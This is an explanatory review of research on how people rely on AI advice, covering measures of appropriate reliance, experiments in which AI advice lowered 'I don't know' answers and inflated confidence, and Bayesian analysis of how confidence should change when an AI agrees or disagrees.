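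Experiments with real users have found similar trade-offs. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images, and explanations shown with confidence scores raised their relative self-reliance but lowered their relative AI reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples had the opposite effect. They raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only showed which features mattered, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Whether either change helps depends on how often the AI is right when it and the user disagree.

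A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they increased people's willingness to follow the advice by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. If advice is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score.

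### Good decisions that turn out badly

Suppose the man has no way of knowing which of the 40 disagreements he is right about. The AI is right in three quarters of them, so his best policy is to switch to the AI's answer every time, which would give him 80% accuracy. But it would also give him the worst possible scores for relative self-reliance (zero) and over-reliance (100%).

Fok and Weld (2023) make this objection in *In Search of Verifiability*. They call the usual approach "outcome-graded" reliance and ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They also imagine an AI giving the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

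Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which counts following the AI as appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person. Whether it is expected to do better depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only the AI's track record can do no better than always following whichever is more accurate overall, the AI or their own judgment, but someone who also knows which kinds of case the AI handles badly can do better than either alone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information people have when they decide.

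Fok and Weld's other example shows that people can have perfect reliance scores and still get poor results. Working alone, one person classifies images with 80% accuracy and another with 50%. An AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both people see exactly when it is right. Both rely on it perfectly, accepting its right answers and solving the rest themselves, but one ends up 82% accurate and the other 55%.

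A simpler way to avoid judging by outcomes is to check whether people follow the AI more when it is more confident. But *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) points out that an AI's confidence may not match its accuracy. In many studies that used this measure, people's reliance followed the AI's confidence more closely, but their final decisions were no better.

### Comparing people with a rational user

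Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a benchmark for sensible reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The benchmark is a rational user who sees the case, the person's initial answer and the AI's advice, knows how often each answer is right in cases of that kind, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. If every right answer is worth the same, this user chooses the answer more likely to be right.

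In the hotel example, suppose the AI is better at judging long reviews. When the man and the AI disagree, the AI is right on 24 of 27 long reviews but only 6 of 13 short ones. A rational user would follow the AI on the long reviews and keep the man's answers on the short ones, for an accuracy of 81% (50 + 24 + 7). Even perfect use of review length would therefore add only one point to the accuracy of always following the AI.

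Guo and colleagues define the reliance level in the same way as the switch rate:

γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | initial answer ≠ AI's answer)

People over-rely if their γ is above the rational user's, and under-rely if it is below. The rational user switches in 27 of the 40 disagreements, as often as the man did without the prompt. By this definition he relied on the AI at the right rate, even though he gave up 60% of the answers that only he had right. He was 75% accurate instead of 81% because he switched his answer on the wrong reviews.

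With the prompt, he switches only 18 times. A rational user limited to 18 switches would use them all on long reviews, where 16 of them should be right. For the 9 long reviews left over, the man's initial answer should be right about once, and he is right about 7 of the short ones. That makes 74% (50 + 16 + 1 + 7). Guo and colleagues can now split the gap between the man and the rational user into two parts:

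- Reliance loss comes from switching too often or too rarely. Here it is 81 − 74 = 7 points.
- Discrimination loss comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Here it is 74 − 72 = 2 points.

Without the prompt, these losses were 0 and 6 points. The prompt made him choose more carefully which advice to follow, but it also made him follow far too little of it. (Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the rational user's gain over the better of the person and the AI alone, so that they can compare experiments.)

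Someone who switches too often or too rarely may only need to know how accurate the AI is overall, but someone who switches in the wrong cases needs help recognising where the AI is likely to fail.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations had failed to help because they caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI more often than the rational user would have, but this caused little of their loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions.

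In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the rational user gained almost nothing from the participants' answers. So however well people had used the advice, they could hardly have done better with the AI than the AI did alone.

In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw it from the start. Those who answered first came closer to relying on the AI the right amount, but were slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that answering first also affected their own results, by making participants cling to their initial answers.

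The benchmark is also hard to estimate, because researchers need to know how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case, and no two cases are the same when they are pieces of text. If researchers use the experiment's own data, the rational user in effect knows every outcome, which brings back the hindsight that Fok and Weld object to. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, but they reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases together. Discrimination loss also doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves. Ma and colleagues examine the second possibility by checking whether a person's self-confidence matches their correctness in each case.

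The benchmark also treats thinking as free. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work the problem out. In a simplified version, where a right answer is worth v and working it out costs effort worth c, the person does better to accept the AI's answer whenever

P(AI is right) > P(person is right) − c/v

If a right answer pays 10 cents and working it out takes effort worth 1 cent, a person can rationally accept an answer from an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they are. An experimenter would call that over-reliance, but paying more for right answers might reduce it more than a warning about the AI would. In experiments that require an initial answer, people have already done much of the work before they see the advice, so these studies may underestimate how often people defer to an AI in ordinary use.

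### Reliance in conversation

Most measures of appropriate reliance need a definite piece of advice and a way to tell whether it is right, and many also need the user's initial answer. Conversations with chatbots often lack one or more of these. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday may have no initial plan of her own. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that a chatbot's response can be partly right, and that personal or ethical questions may have no agreed standard of correctness.

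If researchers can score the quality of an answer, they can check whether following the advice made it better or worse. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* takes this approach. Participants rely on the language model correctly if they change their answer to follow it and their performance improves. If their performance stays the same or gets worse after the change, they have over-relied.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted plausible false information into a chatbot's responses and measured over-reliance by how much of it affected participants' final work. The 77 participants used the chatbot to rank survival items by importance, summarise an article and plan a trip. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keypress, copy and paste, along with pauses of three seconds or more.

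The researchers then grouped similar sequences of actions and compared them with the over-reliance scores. People who passed on little of the false information tended to read the task carefully at the start and often edited text after pasting it. Those who passed on more tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's responses. Some hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the false information.

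A system that recognised these patterns could warn people before they hand in an error. But the study found only correlations between these behaviours and over-reliance, and copying a passage is harmless if the passage is right. The researchers also had to know where the errors were to identify the patterns. And because they scored only the errors that people passed on, someone who rejected everything the chatbot wrote would have scored as well as someone who rejected only the errors.

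People can also rely on an AI without seeing its answer. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, AI teammates could answer some questions on the team's behalf unless the humans muted them in advance. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AI teammates on. The researchers estimate that those teams achieved 79% of the greatest possible gain from muting. Only 9% of the decisions to mute came at the best possible moment, but to find that moment, a team would have needed to know the upcoming questions and the AI's answers.

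## How available AI advice affects confidence and accuracy

Someone who faces a hard question can follow the AI, trust their own judgment, or say they don't know. Most experiments on AI advice require an answer to every question, so they can't show whether having an AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Many also require an initial answer before participants see the advice, although people outside the laboratory can usually consult the AI from the start. To study that situation, researchers compare people who have an AI with people who don't, without asking anyone to reconsider an earlier answer.

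### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers gave a randomly chosen part of each sample access to an AI.

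They chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mostly on text is likely to invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Better-known chatbots often got five of the six questions right, so the experiments show how people respond to bad advice but provide little evidence of how common it is.

In Study 1a, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers used recorded answers in Study 1b. In that study, people gave "I don't know" as 44% of their responses without the AI and 3% with it. In Study 4, the advice appeared beside every question whether or not people wanted it, and the drop was just as large.

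| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
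| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The percentages of correct answers are out of all six questions, including any that people declined to answer. In Study 2, people without the AI said "I don't know" much less often than in the other experiments. Study 2 was the only experiment that asked for a confidence rating after each question, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that this encouraged people to guess.

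### Confidence in wrong answers

Among the unpaid participants in Study 2, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. (This is about two and a half times as high, although the paper's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled".) The share of right answers was 28% without the AI and 10% with it.

People's average confidence was within about two points of their accuracy without the AI, but they were overconfident by about 66 points with it. These figures are approximate because people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 without being told to treat the ratings as probabilities.

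People without the AI declined more questions and presumably felt unsure about those, but this could explain only a small part of the gap. Even if they had rated their confidence at zero on every declined question, their average confidence on the questions they answered would have been only about 36.

Some people must also have followed the advice instead of giving answers that they knew or could have worked out. If people had used it only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", the number of right answers would not have fallen.

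Comparing participants' scores with the recorded advice shows how closely they followed it. Of the 18 recorded answers, three for each question, one describes the turtle in the film *Momo* as green, which the researchers accepted as correct, and another describes white football shirts with blue trim, which is half right. Someone who copied every answer would therefore expect to get between 6% and 11% of the questions right, depending on how the half-right answer is scored. The unpaid participants with the AI got between 7% and 11% right.

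### Paying for accuracy

The unpaid participants faced no penalty for wrong answers, so they had little reason to withhold an answer. In Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues paid other participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

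At the average rates in Study 2, a paid participant would have lost about 7 cents over the six questions without the AI, about 38 cents with it, and nothing by declining every question.

Paying participants helped a little in Study 2. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%. Their confidence (75.9 without payment, 73.5 with it) and their rate of "I don't know" answers barely changed. The researchers thought people might have forgotten the payment rule, so in Study 3 they repeated it with every question. The rate of "I don't know" answers then rose from 2% to 8% among people with the AI, still far below the 41% among paid participants without it.

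Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, but less so when an AI was available. None of the three experiments supported the prediction. Payment changed the rate by similar amounts with and without the AI, or by too little to tell whether the effect differed.

### When half the advice is right

Almost all the advice in those experiments was wrong, so they can't show how confidence changes when good and bad advice are mixed. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied the accuracy of the advice from one question to the next. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

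In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. On a random selection of puzzles, hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong.

People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had the chatbot got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% right when the advice was wrong. Their average confidence was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people who worked alone.

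When half the advice was right, people with the chatbot averaged about 51% correct. They were about 5 points more accurate than people who worked alone but almost 12 points more confident, so the chatbot added some 6 points of overconfidence. Confidence fell by only about one point for each extra puzzle on which the advice was wrong, and this change was not statistically reliable. People got 71% of puzzles right when the advice was correct, so 77% confidence would have been too high even if the chatbot had always been right.

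The third experiment recorded people's confidence on each puzzle. Their confidence averaged 82% on the puzzles where the chatbot was available and 78% on one puzzle where it wasn't. Confidence did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a right answer, so the ratings still distinguished somewhat between right and wrong answers.

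Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got wrong advice followed it 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave classify all of these cases as surrender. This probably overstates how often the chatbot stopped people from thinking. The wrong advice was the same tempting answer that many people reach by themselves, and people without the chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some people might also have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because it accounts for the mistakes people would have made anyway.

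### Overestimating one's score

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports the law-school reasoning experiments mentioned earlier, in which people with an AI overestimated their scores. Everyone was given 20 problems, and the AI group had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each. In the first study, 246 people with the AI got 13.0 problems right on average and estimated that they had got 16.5 right.

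The researchers compared the AI users with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study. In a statistical model, the AI users' tendency to overestimate was about twice that of the earlier group. Because the two groups had taken part in different studies, the researchers included a group without AI in their second study. They also promised all participants in that study extra money for an accurate estimate.

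The 245 people with the AI got 13.3 problems right on average but thought they had got 17.1 right, while the 207 without it got 9.7 right and thought they had got 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four points. The AI raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount, so their overconfidence didn't change.

Confidence ratings were also about equally poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in the two groups, with an average AUC of 0.62 with the AI and 0.61 without it. People with the AI were more confident in individual answers, whether or not the answer was right. They were surer of their wrong answers (83 out of 100) than people without the AI were of their right ones (78).

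Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated their scores the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that, in their statistical model, this effect disappeared among AI users, although the lowest-scoring AI users still overestimated more than the highest-scoring ones. The effect may have disappeared partly because most AI users scored close to 14, so there were smaller differences in performance for their estimates to reflect.

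The results on overconfidence are easier to reconcile given the quality of the advice. Fernandes and colleagues' participants used an AI that averaged 13.65 out of 20, well above people's scores without it, so their accuracy could rise along with their confidence. In the film experiments, the advice was almost always wrong, so accuracy fell even as confidence rose.

### Confidence in oneself

In event-planning experiments, Colombatto and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own ability. When 200 people could choose whether to see advice, self-confidence rose more among those who declined it. But when the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, they concluded that advice "causally boosts" confidence in oneself as well as in the AI.

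The detailed results support a narrower claim about confidence in oneself. On average, people who received advice ended no more confident in their own planning than people who didn't (p = .999). What differed was how closely their ratings after the task followed their ratings before it. In units where 0 is average confidence and 1 is one standard deviation above it, the two relationships were roughly:

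- Without advice: confidence after = 0.79 × confidence before
- With advice: confidence after = 0.68 × confidence before

These formulas predict a final rating of −0.68 with advice and −0.79 without it for someone who began one standard deviation below average, and 0.68 with advice and 0.79 without it for someone who began one standard deviation above. Advice therefore slightly raised confidence among people who started low and lowered it by the same amount among those who started high, leaving the average unchanged. The evidence for even this small effect is weak, because the difference between the slopes was only just statistically significant (p = .042).

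The effect on confidence in the AI was clearer. People who received advice rated the AI's information higher afterwards, by about a quarter of a standard deviation after adjusting for their earlier ratings. Everyone then planned a later event without help, and those who had received advice were no more or less confident in themselves than those who had never seen it.

Plans made with AI advice covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for plans made without it. But the researchers had secretly removed three important steps from the AI's text, and people who saw that text included only 18% of those steps, compared with 25% for people who didn't. An incomplete AI answer can therefore make people overlook things they might have thought of alone, even when it makes them no more confident in their abilities.

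### Why confidence rises

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people accept an AI's answer because it is fluent and sounds plausible, and that a fluent answer lowers how certain they need to feel before responding. Their experiments can't confirm either claim because they didn't compare fluent answers with hesitant ones, or an AI with another source. The comparison group had no advice, so advice from a friend or a search engine might have had the same effect.

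People may not have changed their standard for answering either. The AI may have made them surer, so that more of their answers met the standard they already had. Someone who is 76% sure has no reason to say "I don't know", however strict she usually is. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of fluency from that of trusting the AI or feeling that less is at stake in answering. Because they didn't record initial answers, they also can't tell how much of the confidence came from advice that matched what people already thought.

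Another explanation is that people take credit for the AI's work. Earlier research found that people who look things up on the internet come to overrate their own knowledge, and Marcoccia and colleagues and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that AI advice may have a similar effect. If so, people should think better of their own abilities after using an AI. The event-planning study, which used random assignment, found no such rise on average.

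Fernandes and colleagues' first study gives further evidence against this explanation. Before the task, participants estimated that they would solve 11.6 of the 20 problems without AI. Afterward, they estimated that they would have solved 11.6 without AI, but 16.5 with it. They credited the AI with the difference of about five problems, and using it did not raise their estimate of what they could do alone.

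A simpler explanation is that people expect the AI to be right. The same participants thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 problems by itself, but it averaged 13.65. If they believed that, it made sense to expect a score of 16 or 17 after following its advice. Much of their overconfidence in their own results could therefore be overconfidence in the AI. Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2 in both studies.

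The puzzle experiments also fit this explanation. People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong advice. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot could have affected that trust.

But expecting the AI to be right does not easily explain the effect of payment in the film experiments. If people were confident in the advice, paying them for right answers should have made them ask for it at least as often. Instead, they asked less often and got more answers right, which suggests that some of them had doubts they acted on only when they were paid for right answers. They might also have suspected a trick or looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record. Lookups are a less likely explanation in Studies 3 and 4, where payment didn't improve the accuracy of people without the AI.

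In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid 20 cents for each right answer, with entry into a $20 lottery, and told people after every puzzle whether they had got it right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, rejection of wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%, and acceptance of right advice rose slightly, from 88% to 92%. This suggests they became more selective, since a general distrust of the chatbot would not have improved both. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped. People also had little chance to learn how reliable the chatbot was, because it was available on only six puzzles.

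### Is it irrational to follow wrong advice?

One objection to the film experiments is that the researchers rigged them. Participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail, and nobody told them afterwards whether each answer was right. Fok and Weld do not judge reliance by its outcome, so by their standard, following the AI was appropriate if AI had usually answered simple factual questions correctly for participants before.

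Marcoccia and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that following AI advice is usually rational, and say they used wrong advice for that reason. A fall in "I don't know" responses after good advice may only mean that people have learned the answer, but the researchers argue that a fall after bad advice can't be "sensible delegation to a reliable tool".

This reply only partly succeeds. The tool was unreliable, but participants may have had good reason to think it was reliable, and the researchers did not measure whether they thought so. The effect of payment is a better argument. Marcoccia and colleagues take it to show that people could use their own judgment when motivated, so the AI had changed their willingness to use it, not their ability. But paid participants with the AI still answered at most 17% of the questions correctly. They may have been unable to tell which advice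 was wrong, in which case their mistakes reflect limited information more than a failure to think.

Marcoccia and colleagues also say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the AI is usually right. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy where the AI is statistically better than the person.

Their first experiment allows a rough estimate of when having the AI is worthwhile. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the puzzles, people who have it should get this share right:

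accuracy with AI = 0.710p + 0.315(1 − p)

This exceeds people's unaided accuracy of 0.458 whenever p is above about 0.36. So a chatbot that was wrong more often than right could still have raised people's average accuracy on these puzzles, as long as they used it in the same way. People can therefore be more accurate overall with an AI and still be badly overconfident on the questions it gets wrong.

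## How confidence changes when the AI agrees or disagrees

If we know how sure a person was and how accurate an AI is, we can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to calculate how much the person's confidence should change when the AI agrees or disagrees. Some experimental results that look like bias are what the formula predicts, so the calculation is worth doing before looking at any experiment.

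### What an ideal reasoner would do

Suppose a woman answers 100 questions with two options each. She is 60% confident in every answer, and 60 of them are right. An AI is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers. It agrees with her on 48 of the 60 questions she got right and 8 of the 40 she got wrong. When it agrees, she is right 48 times out of 56, so her confidence should rise to 86%. It disagrees on the other 44 questions, where she is right 12 times and the AI is right 32 times, so she should switch to its answer with 73% confidence.

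If p is her confidence in her initial answer and a is the AI's accuracy, the general formulas are:

confidence after agreement = pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

belief in the initial answer after disagreement = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, they give:

| Initial confidence | Confidence if the AI agrees | Belief in initial answer if it disagrees | Final answer after disagreement |
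|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 27% | The AI's, at 73% |
| 80% | 94% | 50% | Either, at 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | Her own, at 69% |

An ideal reasoner switches whenever her confidence is below the AI's accuracy. If the AI was 80% accurate, the quiz participant who began 65% sure of New York was right to switch to Rome, but her final confidence should have been 68% rather than the 75% she gave.

Disagreement can therefore raise a person's reported confidence, as it did in the quiz. The woman who starts at 60% switches answers and ends up 73% sure of the new one, while someone who starts at 90% keeps her answer but her confidence falls to 69%.

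### Shared mistakes and unknown accuracy

A person and an AI often work from the same evidence, such as the same X-ray, and may make the same mistakes. Suppose they are both right about 55 of 100 questions and both wrong about 15, while only the AI is right about 25 and only the person about 5. The person is still right 60% of the time and the AI 80%. But when they agree, the person can be only 79% confident in their shared answer (55 out of 70), which is less than if their errors were independent. When they disagree, the person can be 83% confident in the AI's answer (25 out of 30), which is more than if their errors were independent.

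People also rarely know how accurate the AI is. Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that the AI is right 80% of the time or no better than a coin flip. If she is 90% confident and it disagrees, her confidence should fall only to 83%, because the disagreement also lowers the chance that the AI is 80% accurate, from 50% to 34%. It is reasonable to discount disagreement in this way.

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people learn about advisors in a similar way. Without feedback, people judge an advisor's accuracy partly by whether it agrees with them when they are confident. Pescetelli and Yeung also found that this method distorts trust when the person and the advisor tend to make the same errors, because an advisor that repeats a confident person's mistakes will seem accurate to that person.

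### A symptom checker that agreed half the time

In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people diagnosed patients from short descriptions of their symptoms. For each of eight cases, participants chose one of three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation with a two- or three-sentence explanation, and chose and rated again. The researchers had scripted the advice to agree with each person's initial answer in four cases and disagree in the other four.

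| Advice | Cases | Changed diagnosis | Confidence before | Confidence after | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 324 | 1.2% | 4.46 | 5.42 | 2.7 seconds |
| Disagreed | 324 | 45.7% | 4.42 | 4.34 | 6.0 seconds |

Confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by 0.09 after disagreement. The fall is an average of two opposite changes. Confidence fell by 0.36 points in the 176 cases where people kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed. In the 148 cases where they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

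The experiment can't show whether people were right to switch. The researchers had no medical training, took the symptoms from an artificially generated dataset, and did not score the diagnoses as right or wrong. The participants were mostly young (85% were under 35), and the researchers recruited most of them through their own networks.

### Is it confirmation bias?

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the results as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. They argue that someone equally sensitive to both kinds of advice would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gained after agreement.

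Even among ideal reasoners, average confidence need not rise after agreement by as much as it falls after disagreement. Suppose one person starts at 60% confidence and another at 90%, as in the table above. After agreement, their reported confidence rises by an average of 16.5 points (26 for the first and 7 for the second). After disagreement, it falls by an average of only 4 points, because the first person switches to the AI's answer and gains 13 points, while the second keeps their own and loses 21. Neither person is biased, but their averages show the same asymmetry that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found.

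The researchers partly addressed this objection by repeating the analysis using only the 76.5% of cases in which people kept their initial diagnosis, so that both ratings were about the same answer. The difference between agreement and disagreement was 1.08 points in these cases, compared with 1.01 in the full data.

That rules out the idea that the whole difference comes from rating a new answer. But any reasonable person's confidence should respond differently to agreement and disagreement. To support confirmation bias, the rise after agreement has to be too large relative to the fall after disagreement. The rise was larger than the fall (0.96 against 0.36). The example of the two reasoners doesn't explain this, because the one who kept their answer lost more confidence than the average gain.

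Differences in how much people trusted the AI could explain this result. Nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was, so they had to guess. Those who had a low opinion of it would tend to keep their answers when it disagreed, and would have little reason to lose confidence. The cases where people kept their answers would therefore overrepresent these people, while the cases where the AI agreed include everybody.

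Suppose everyone is 60% sure of one diagnosis and gives the other two 20% each. Half of them believe the AI is right 80% of the time, and the other half believe it is right 50% of the time. All of them apply Bayes' rule perfectly.

| | Believes the AI is 80% accurate | Believes the AI is 50% accurate | Average change | Change in the experiment (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agrees | Rises to 92% | Rises to 75% | +24 | +0.96 |
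| AI disagrees | Switches, at 67% (+7) | Stays, at 50% (−10) | −2 | −0.09 (switched +0.24, stayed −0.36) |

These invented people reproduce the whole pattern, including the roughly even split between staying and switching. They would also pass the researchers' extra check, because the gap between agreement and disagreement would be 34 points among unchanged answers, compared with 25 in all cases.

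I chose the numbers in an example like this to fit, so it doesn't prove that the participants were unbiased.

 It does show that the averages can't distinguish a biased group from an unbiased one whose members disagree about how good the AI is.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues point out that every participant received both agreeing and disagreeing advice, so stable differences between people can't explain the contrast between the two. This is true of the contrast as a whole, because the AI's disagreements were scripted. But participants chose when to switch, so the 176 cases where they didn't are not a random sample. Most participants (79%) switched at least once, so the same person probably switched on some cases and not others, depending on how sure they were and how convincing the explanation sounded.

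The researchers also cite the finding that people took about twice as long to decide after the AI disagreed with them as after it agreed. This fits confirmation bias, but it fits ordinary reasoning equally well, because an ideal reasoner never has a reason to switch when the AI agrees and so has nothing left to decide.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite better evidence for a real bias from research on human advice. In an experiment by Kappes and colleagues, people could change a bet on their own judgment after seeing a partner's. They took account of the partner's confidence when the partner agreed with them, but not when the partner disagreed. An ideal reasoner would take a confident objection more seriously than a hesitant one, and doubts about the partner's accuracy don't easily explain why people ignored the difference only when the partner disagreed.

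Unjustified high confidence can also make people resist new evidence. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, altered the images in a visual task so that people felt slightly surer without becoming more accurate. Participants whose confidence rose more changed their minds less often (a correlation of −0.69). Someone who is 90% sure of an answer may be right to keep it given that confidence, but the confidence itself may be wrong.

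### When the advice always disagrees

*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Each of 440 participants had a short conversation with another player, then decided how much money to give that player. Participants next predicted how much the other player had given them, rated their confidence, saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, and made a final prediction. The researchers always set the estimate above or below the participant's first prediction.

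Average confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among people who rejected the AI's estimate. The symptom-checker experiment had the same difference between people who kept their answers and people who switched. Even an ideal reasoner would show this difference, because someone who keeps an answer despite an objection should be less sure of it, while someone who adopts the advice is rating a new prediction that the AI supports. The larger fall among people who rejected the advice therefore does not show that they were wrong to reject it.

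Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Among people whose confidence matched well, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Among people whose confidence matched poorly, it made less difference to whether they moved. The first group therefore used their confidence much as the switching rule recommends, although the estimate contained no information about the other player.

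The experiment had no group that predicted twice without advice, so it can't show how much of the fall in confidence the advice caused. If answering again raised these participants' confidence, as it did for the students in Fujisaki and colleagues' study, the advice lowered it by more than the measured fall.

### Measuring both beliefs on one scale

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their probability, so both answers concerned the same statement. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs. One randomly chosen belief determined each person's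 chance of a $6 bonus, under a rule that rewards honest answers.

The AI was right about 76% of the photographs. Participants' initial beliefs favored the correct answer 62% of the time, and their final beliefs did so 66% of the time. The advice helped, but participants would have done much better if they had always followed it.

People left their belief unchanged in 78.6% of cases. Beliefs moved towards the advice by 7 points on average over all cases, so they must have moved by about 33 points on average in the cases where people changed them. An average change in confidence can therefore combine cases with no movement and cases with very large movement.

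The size of the average change depended on the initial belief. The right-hand column shows the value given by Bayes' rule if the AI's errors are independent of the participant's. It uses the AI's accuracy, which was about 83% for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21.

| Initial belief that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average final belief | Ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
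| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| About 70% | Over 21 | About 70% | 87% |
| 98% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

People changed their confidence most when the AI contradicted a belief they had seemed almost certain of, and they changed it much more than the formula recommends. When they were unsure, they changed it too little. When the AI agreed with them, their confidence hardly changed, even if they had been only 70% sure.

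The AI's disagreement had more effect than its agreement, which is nearly the opposite of confirmation bias. The large shifts away from near-certainty may also have been sensible. The median participant's initial beliefs had a Brier score of 0.267, worse than answering 50% every time, so many of the initial beliefs near 0% or 100% must have been far too extreme. The AI's disagreement gave people a reason to correct them.

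Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule describes the averages well. On this rule, people take "More likely Over 21" to mean that the probability is at least 50%. If their belief already fits, they leave it alone. If not, they move part of the way to 50%:

final belief = 0.44 × initial belief + 0.56 × 50%

Under the rule, a belief of 2.5% would become about 29%, close to the 32% in the data. The rule captured 91% of the variation that was predictable from the initial belief and the recommendation. A version of Bayes' rule that allows people to give too much or too little weight to the evidence captured 42%.

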